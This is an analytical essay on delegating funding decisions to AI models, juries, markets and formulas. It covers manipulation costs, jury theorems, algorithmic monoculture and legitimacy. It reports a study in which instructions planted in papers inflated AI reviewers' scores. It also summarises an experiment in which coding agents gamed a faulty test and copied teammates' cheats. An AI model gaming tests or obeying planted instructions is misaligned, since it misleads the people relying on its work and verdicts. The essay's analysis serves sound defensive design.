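A random check is good at catching errors that appear throughout a list but can easily miss a single false entry. Suppose the maintainer of a popular project adds a friend's trivial package as a dependency to get it a share of the money. The GG24 contest covered 3,677 links between projects and their dependencies, and the organisers had collected about 240 judgements on dependencies. If each judgement compared two dependencies, together they covered at most 480 links, or 13%.

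Even if jurors recognised every fake they saw, a cheat would get away with it 87% of the time. Someone who stands to gain $100 would not be deterred by losing it when caught, because they would be no worse off than before. To deter them, a fine on top of that loss would have to exceed $100 × 0.87/0.13, or about $670. Jurors may also fail to recognise a fake, because they are asked which of two packages is more valuable, not whether the link is genuine.

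### A market with interested traders

Yeung and colleagues moved towards a betting market partly because the contest encouraged people to submit many slightly different lists, hoping one would win. Betting real money removes that incentive. Each project has a token that eventually pays out according to the weight the jury gives the project, and the token's market price sets the project's share of the grant.

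In the trial, ten model builders traded with a subsidy. Five made a profit and three made a small loss, which the organisers considered good news. For GG24, subsidised traders keep any profit and, if they lose, return only what is left. This rewards accuracy, but the traders, like the forecasters in the Optimism trial, risk none of their own money.

The organisers argue that attempts to cheat strengthen the market, because a project that overpays for its own token gives a profit to whoever sells it. But the project also gets a larger grant. In GG24, raising its weight from 1% to 2% would bring in another $3,500. Suppose it pays an average of 1.5 cents for tokens that later pay out 1 cent. It loses half a cent per token, so it still gains overall unless it has to buy more than 700,000 tokens, which would cost $10,500. That is seven times what all traders had placed when the organisers reported.

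The number of tokens it would need depends on liquidity, the money organisers put into the market so that people can always trade. Too much liquidity keeps prices close to their starting point, and too little makes them swing wildly. The organisers concede that the amount of liquidity unduly influences the final weights. In the trial they supplied about $44,000 and got back about $38,000, so the market cost them roughly $6,000.

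Gitcoin's rules for the round allow a human evaluator's judgement to replace the market's weight if the organisers suspect manipulation or if the price is unusually volatile. This makes buying a higher weight riskier, but it also gives the organisers discretion that the market was supposed to remove.

A committee of three has even more power, because it decides which judgements count. Anyone with an ENS name, a kind of username on Ethereum, can submit judgements, so one person could vote under several names or vote to help a list they had entered. The committee is meant to prevent this and weed out poor answers. One member runs the round, and the other two come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose projects were among those in the trial and carried over to GG24. They have a conflict of interest, though they may still act fairly. The organisers call the arrangement a stopgap and have invited suggestions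 for a better one. They also added Deep Funding's own software project to the list of recipients by hand.

By Buterin's four tests, Deep Funding as run in GG24 is only a partial improvement on a committee. Its prices and most of its data are open, but a few insiders can affect the result, it needs three linked markets, and the scoring method has changed between rounds.

### Proposed repairs

Yeung and colleagues propose paid challenges to catch errors that random sampling misses. Anyone who thinks a weight is wrong could pay for a jury to evaluate it. Yeung and colleagues expect few challenges, because the threat of one should be enough to discourage manipulation.

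This would work best for projects that receive too little. If an evaluation costs $500, a project that gets $2,000 but deserves $5,000 has good reason to pay for one. But if a project gets $3,000 too much, the other 97 lose only about $31 each, so none of them gains by paying $500 to correct it. A trader could make the challenge worthwhile by betting against the overvalued project before paying for it. Any challenge is also risky because jurors make mistakes. If a single juror decides and is right 75% of the time, one justified challenge in four will fail.

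Bonds would address false dependencies more directly. Anyone who adds a link to the map would put down money and lose it if the market or a juror ranked the new dependency below the top 128. This would act as a fine, which random checks lack, but a $670 bond would deter many honest maintainers of small packages.

Niemerg recommends making jury service a condition of funding, so that each of the 98 projects must supply at least one juror. This would multiply the number of jurors and bring in people who know the software well, but it would also fill the jury with people competing for the same money. The organisers could reduce this conflict of interest by never showing jurors their own project or its closest rivals, but groups of maintainers could still agree to favour one another.

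In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez suggests asking jurors only which of two projects is more valuable, choosing the most informative pairs and filtering out unreliable jurors. Dropping the multiplier would have prevented the 999-times vote, but the organisers kept it because they feared that simple choices would spread the money too evenly and reward teams that split one project into several. Gasquez would instead fix the shares in advance, with the largest going to the top project, a smaller one to the second, and so on. Jurors and models would then determine only the order, though someone would still have to choose the shares.

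He would also let developers, funders and users each maintain their own set of weights, and a funding organisation could choose among them. This may suit current conditions better than a single official list. In March 2026 Buterin praised Deep Funding for rewarding merit and preserving human control, but said its design belonged to a "stable era", according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*. That design assumes that many people will agree to put large sums through one mechanism. Using several lists removes that assumption but creates another opportunity for favouritism, since whoever runs the round could pick the list that pays their associates most. A funder could prevent this by committing to one list before seeing how much each project would receive.

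## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to choose a mechanism

Every mechanism described so far depends on a choice people make in advance. They write the prompt, appoint the jury, define the metric or pick the formula's inputs, and the mechanism applies that choice to cases they have not seen. A funder that commits to one list of weights, for example, has made its main decision before the money moves. The mechanisms differ in the errors they make, how people attack them and who is accountable for the result.

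| Mechanism | Typical error | How people attack it | Who answers for it | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Repeats one misreading in every similar case | Hidden or misleading text in an application; a quiet change to the prompt | Whoever chose the model and wrote the prompt | The cancelled US humanities grants |
| Human jury | A second jury would often decide differently | Friendship, status and favours | The members and the body that appointed them | The duplicate committees at NeurIPS |
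| Betting market | Bad prices when few people trade; credit for growth that needed no grant | Bidding up the price; inflating the metric | The organisation that chose the metric and follows the price | The Optimism trial |
| Fixed rule | Fails everyone whose situation its authors did not foresee | Faking the inputs | The rule's authors and the agency that applies it | Robodebt |
| Jury-checked hybrid | Learns the jurors' quirks and misses rare fraud | False entries that the sample will probably miss | The organisers, who decide which judgements count | Deep Funding |

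An attack on a model, like the model's own errors, can repeat across many cases. A passage that misleads the model in one application may well do the same in the next hundred, whereas someone who befriends a juror influences one vote.

### What errors and manipulation cost

An example with invented figures shows how these differences affect the choice. A fund receives 10,000 applications and approves 2,000. Human review costs $200 per application and gets 15% of decisions wrong. A model costs $0.50 per application and gets 20% wrong. An ordinary error, such as funding a decent project instead of a slightly better one, costs $1,000.

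Human review: 10,000 × $200 + 1,500 × $1,000 = $3.5 million

Model: 10,000 × $0.50 + 2,000 × $1,000 = $2.005 million

The model makes 500 more errors but saves almost $2 million on reviewing. It would stay cheaper until its error rate reached about 35%. But if an ordinary error cost more than about $4,000, the extra errors would outweigh the saving.

Now suppose some applicants trick the model into approving worthless projects, and each such approval wastes $20,000. The model's advantage of $1.495 million is gone after 75 of them, or 0.75% of applicants. In general, the break-even share is

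*s* = (*h* − *m* − (*e*ₘ − *e*ₕ)*L*) / *W*

where *h* and *m* are the costs of reviewing one application by human and by model, *e*ₕ and *e*ₘ are their error rates, *L* is the cost of an ordinary error and *W* is the waste from a manipulated approval. Here that gives (200 − 0.50 − 0.05 × 1,000)/20,000, or about 0.75%. If applicants also fool human reviewers, *s* is the difference between the two rates of success.

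A fund with no defences could easily reach 0.75%. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted instructions in papers that AI reviewers had scored below 8. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about 71% of these papers then scored 8 or higher. At that rate, 106 dishonest applicants out of 10,000 would be enough to reach 0.75%.

Spot checks and clawbacks (recovering money after payment) raise the break-even point. I assume a careful check costs $200 and catches 80% of manipulated applications, and I ignore the legal costs of recovering money.

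| Safeguard | Cost of checking | Average loss per application that fools the model | Break-even share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | 0.75% |
| Check a random tenth of approvals before paying | $40,000 | $18,400 | 0.79% |
| Recover half of the wasted money | $0 | $10,000 | 1.5% |
| Check every approval before paying | $400,000 | $4,000 | 2.7% |
| Check every approval and recover half of the remaining waste | $400,000 | $2,000 | 5.5% |

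Checking a tenth of approvals barely changes the break-even point, but it is a good way to detect that manipulation is happening. If 75 of the 2,000 approvals are manipulated, a sample of 200 should contain seven or eight of them, and the chance that the checker notices none is below 1%. Once the checker notices one, the fund can start checking every approval, which it can afford because the model has already removed 8,000 applications. Checking approvals doesn't help applicants the model wrongly rejected, however. Expecting to recover half of the money may also be optimistic, since a dishonest applicant will probably have spent it.

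As in Deep Funding, checks deter people only if they lose something when caught. When the fund checks a tenth of approvals, a cheat has an 8% chance of getting caught, so a fine would have to exceed $230,000 to make a $20,000 fraud unprofitable. When it checks all of them, a fine of just over $5,000 is enough.

Many funds can't fine applicants. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) works out the best procedure for an organisation that can't charge or fine applicants and can verify fewer of them than it has grants. The procedure gives grants to the strongest applicants who clear certain cut-offs and distributes the remaining grants by lottery. The lottery presumably helps because weak applicants who tell the truth have a chance of winning, which they would lose if the fund caught them exaggerating.

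### Condorcet's jury theorem

Because a model is cheap to run, a fund might try to reduce errors by asking it many times and taking the majority answer. The case for majorities goes back to the 1785 jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

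With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For 101 voters, the same calculation adds up every way of getting at least 51 right answers:

Σₖ₌₅₁¹⁰¹ C(101, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. But 101 copies of one model that all give the same answer are right together or wrong together, so their majority stays at 60%.

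Voters' errors can still be correlated when the voters are kept apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret without talking to each other still share evidence, concepts and methods. When the shared evidence is misleading, most of them may be wrong.

Suppose one application in five contains a misleading claim. Each voter judges these applications correctly 40% of the time and the others 65% of the time, for an average of 60%. If the voters' errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote of 101 people is right on 99.9% of the straightforward applications but only 2% of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is about 80%, compared with 98% if each voter had an independent 60% chance of being right on every application. Adding voters makes the majority even less accurate on the misleading applications.

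The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer. If two members of a cooperative want different things from it, a larger majority doesn't show that either of them is mistaken.

Using models from different companies helps, but not much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the sentences in 1,000 pairs relate, for example whether one follows from the other. 100 people had also judged these pairs. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Kohli estimates that the nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven.

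The same calculation for human annotators on three sets of questions gave four to six independent votes. That comparison favours people, because the right answer was whichever one most human annotators chose.

Trading does not restore independence either. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model in a betting market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

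*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that estimates like these depend on what an analyst counts as independent, and that some almost vanish under a different baseline. Two models may both fail a question simply because it is hard. Kohli adjusted for difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, and at least two-thirds of the shortfall remained on every set of questions. A different measure of difficulty might explain more of the shortfall.

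### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Separate organisations can also share errors when many of them make decisions with the same algorithm, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each organisation's own. For example, if two funds each choose one project from the same ranking, and it puts two bad projects at the top, both funds choose badly. An independent ranking for the second fund might be less accurate on average, but it could avoid that mistake.

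Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied a more general version of the model and proved that organisations choosing their advice selfishly lose at most half of the best possible total value. They call this close to optimal, which seems generous for a guarantee that allows so large a loss.

Critics of monoculture worry most about people whom every organisation rejects. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be jobless whether the firms share one algorithm or each use their own. This weakens what one might conclude from the simulation by Kim and colleagues, which counted interviews, not jobs. But grants differ from jobs because a charity can accept ten grants, while a person usually takes one job. If ten funds rank charities with the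 same model, the same few charities could win everywhere, leaving more of the others with nothing.

Hedden and Raghavan find the evidence mixed on whether a single algorithm is easier to manipulate than many. Everyone can target a single algorithm, but when there are many, an applicant can still pick one and concentrate on fooling it. Averaging several algorithms' scores should make tricks less effective, since a trick that raises one score barely changes the average, while a real improvement raises them all. They also note that discrimination may be easier to detect when a single algorithm determines the results.

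### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that can read one another's work may also copy each other's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

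Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Agents could learn from the cheat how to pass the test, whether or not it was labeled as rejected.

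Warnings worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record contained one cheat that nobody had accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on their next problem, 70% of the time compared with 32% for the others. This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

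The results may not apply to every model or task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, all involved programming, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A fund should test models in the kind of team it plans to use, because a model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team.

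Nobody has run this experiment with grant reviews, but the same thing could plausibly happen there. Suppose AI reviewers share a log, and one approves a budget because the columns add up, without opening the suppliers' quotes. If the log marks that review as accepted, others may start skipping the quotes too. The fund can reduce this risk by hiding reviewers' decisions from one another, starting a new session for each application, and checking each review before marking it as accepted.

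### Conditions that favour delegation

Delegating decisions to a model saves the most when there are many of them. Reviewing 20 applications by hand costs only $4,000 at the invented price, and a sample from 20 is too small to measure the model's error rate. Each decision should also be small, because expensive errors can quickly outweigh the saving.

The case for letting an AI decide is also stronger when decisions are reversible. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. A fund can make its grant decisions reversible by waiting two weeks between announcing grants and paying them.

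A person should be able to tell whether a decision was right. When experts disagree about half of the cases, the result of a spot check depends mostly on which expert does it. A clear criterion helps. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in US administrative law, under which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. His subject is using AI to govern AI, but a prompt needs such a principle just as much. "Fund groups that teach children to swim" would qualify, while "fund worthwhile groups" leaves the model to decide which groups are worthwhile.

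Applicants should have little to gain by manipulating the model. An applicant for a $300 grant is less likely than an applicant for $3 million to spend a week testing wordings.

Finally, the decision needs a mandate. Caputo notes that US courts expect Congress to be extremely explicit when it delegates major questions. By the same reasoning, permission to use AI "to improve efficiency" might cover sorting forms but not deciding which hospital to close.

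Most of these conditions can make up for one another, but an accurate model can't make up for the lack of a mandate. A fund that can't easily check its decisions may still delegate very small ones, and a fund where the incentive to cheat is strong can manage it by checking every approval.

### Three invented cases

A regional fund receives 5,000 applications from sports clubs and choirs for $500 equipment grants. To qualify, a club must be based in the region, have at least ten members and want to buy something its members will share. Ordinary software can check the first two conditions against a register, so a fixed rule is enough for those. Deciding whether a trailer or a set of costumes counts as shared equipment takes some judgement, which a model can provide. Each error costs $500, staff can recognise it in minutes, and the fund can pay a wrongly refused club later. The main danger is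 one person inventing forty clubs, which the register should catch. The fund can let the model approve grants if the board has approved the method and the application form describes it.

A fund should be more careful about refusals. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a system for distributing humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for human review but says it "may not reject anyone on its own". If the model would refuse 1,500 clubs and a person spends three minutes on each, the queue takes 75 hours. That is reasonable for a fund that saves the review time on the other 3,500. In the EU, the AI Act requires human oversight of systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, although *AllotNet* notes that a charity acting on its own behalf may fall outside that rule.

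**An absent member's vote on a merger.** A credit union with 900 members is voting on whether to merge with a larger one. One member is at sea and cannot be reached. A year ago she authorised an AI agent to vote for her and told it she wanted low fees and a local branch. The merger would cut fees and close the branch.

This case meets almost none of the conditions. The decision is made once and can't be undone, and her instructions could support a vote either way. She may not have had a merger in mind when she authorized the agent. The people behind the merger also have a lot to gain from wording that appeals to AI readers, and if 300 members use the same model, one misleading passage could shift 300 votes.

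The agent should abstain unless she has left specific instructions. But if the merger needs the support of two-thirds of all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. It would be better for the agent to ask her before she sails whether she would give up the branch for lower fees, and then vote as she chose. She could also appoint a friend who knows how she would weigh the two.

A city has a housing budget of $60 million to divide between repairing public housing, building new homes and helping people pay rent. This is one large decision with consequences that last for decades. The city must weigh the needs of families in damp flats against those of families with no flat, and no spot check can show that it weighed them correctly. Elected councillors should decide, because voters have given them the authority and can remove them.

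The council can still delegate smaller tasks. A model could summarise the evidence for each option, if staff check the summary. A betting market could forecast how many families each plan would rehouse, but its price wouldn't measure how much rehousing matters compared with repairs. Once the council has divided the money, a published formula could set rent support. If the council also decides that homes with mould and young children come first, a model could sort 8,000 repair requests for inspection, which is much like sorting the small-grant forms.

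### The objection that some decisions should stay human

Many people would object to giving the housing budget to a model even if it divided the money perfectly. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that government has a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must be answerable, however capable the system. They see answering for a decision as part of governing, so better output can't replace it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes a system that classifies every benefit claim correctly but gives the people affected no way to challenge the rule. It adds that institutions learn to hear objections and make exceptions through practice, and could lose these skills if AI takes over too much of the work. A fund could guard against that by having people decide a random tenth of its cases from start to finish,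 which would also provide a spot check.

*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly, don't apply to rule by AI. It objects instead that people governed by AI would have too little opportunity to achieve anything morally important together.

On the other side, Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the claim that people have a right to a human decision, which EU data protection law partly recognises. He considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, ensure individual attention or prevent wider harm to society, and concludes that none of these justifies a general right. Insisting on human decisions can also produce worse results. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool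 for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and people choosing without it found far fewer. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protections for fair process, privacy and equality.

He would still keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgement and those where there is nothing measurable to predict. The housing budget involves moral judgement, so he would probably agree with Engin and colleagues that a machine should not decide it.

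In another reply, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that secrecy makes a government illegitimate when it leads rulers to violate their duties to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties. But the officials who use an algorithm still do, as Judge McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants made clear, so this reply does little to excuse them.

The objection is a strong reason to require that a person set the rule, explain it, hear appeals and be able to change it, but a weaker reason to require that a person judge every case. Governments already pay benefits by formula, and few people consider that illegitimate when a parliament has openly adopted the formula.

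But a prompt's results are harder to predict than a formula's. If the prompt is only "house the neediest first", the model has to choose between a widow and a slightly poorer couple with two incomes, and no elected person has made that choice. The council can decide who comes first and write that into the prompt, or it can leave such cases to an official who must give the family reasons.
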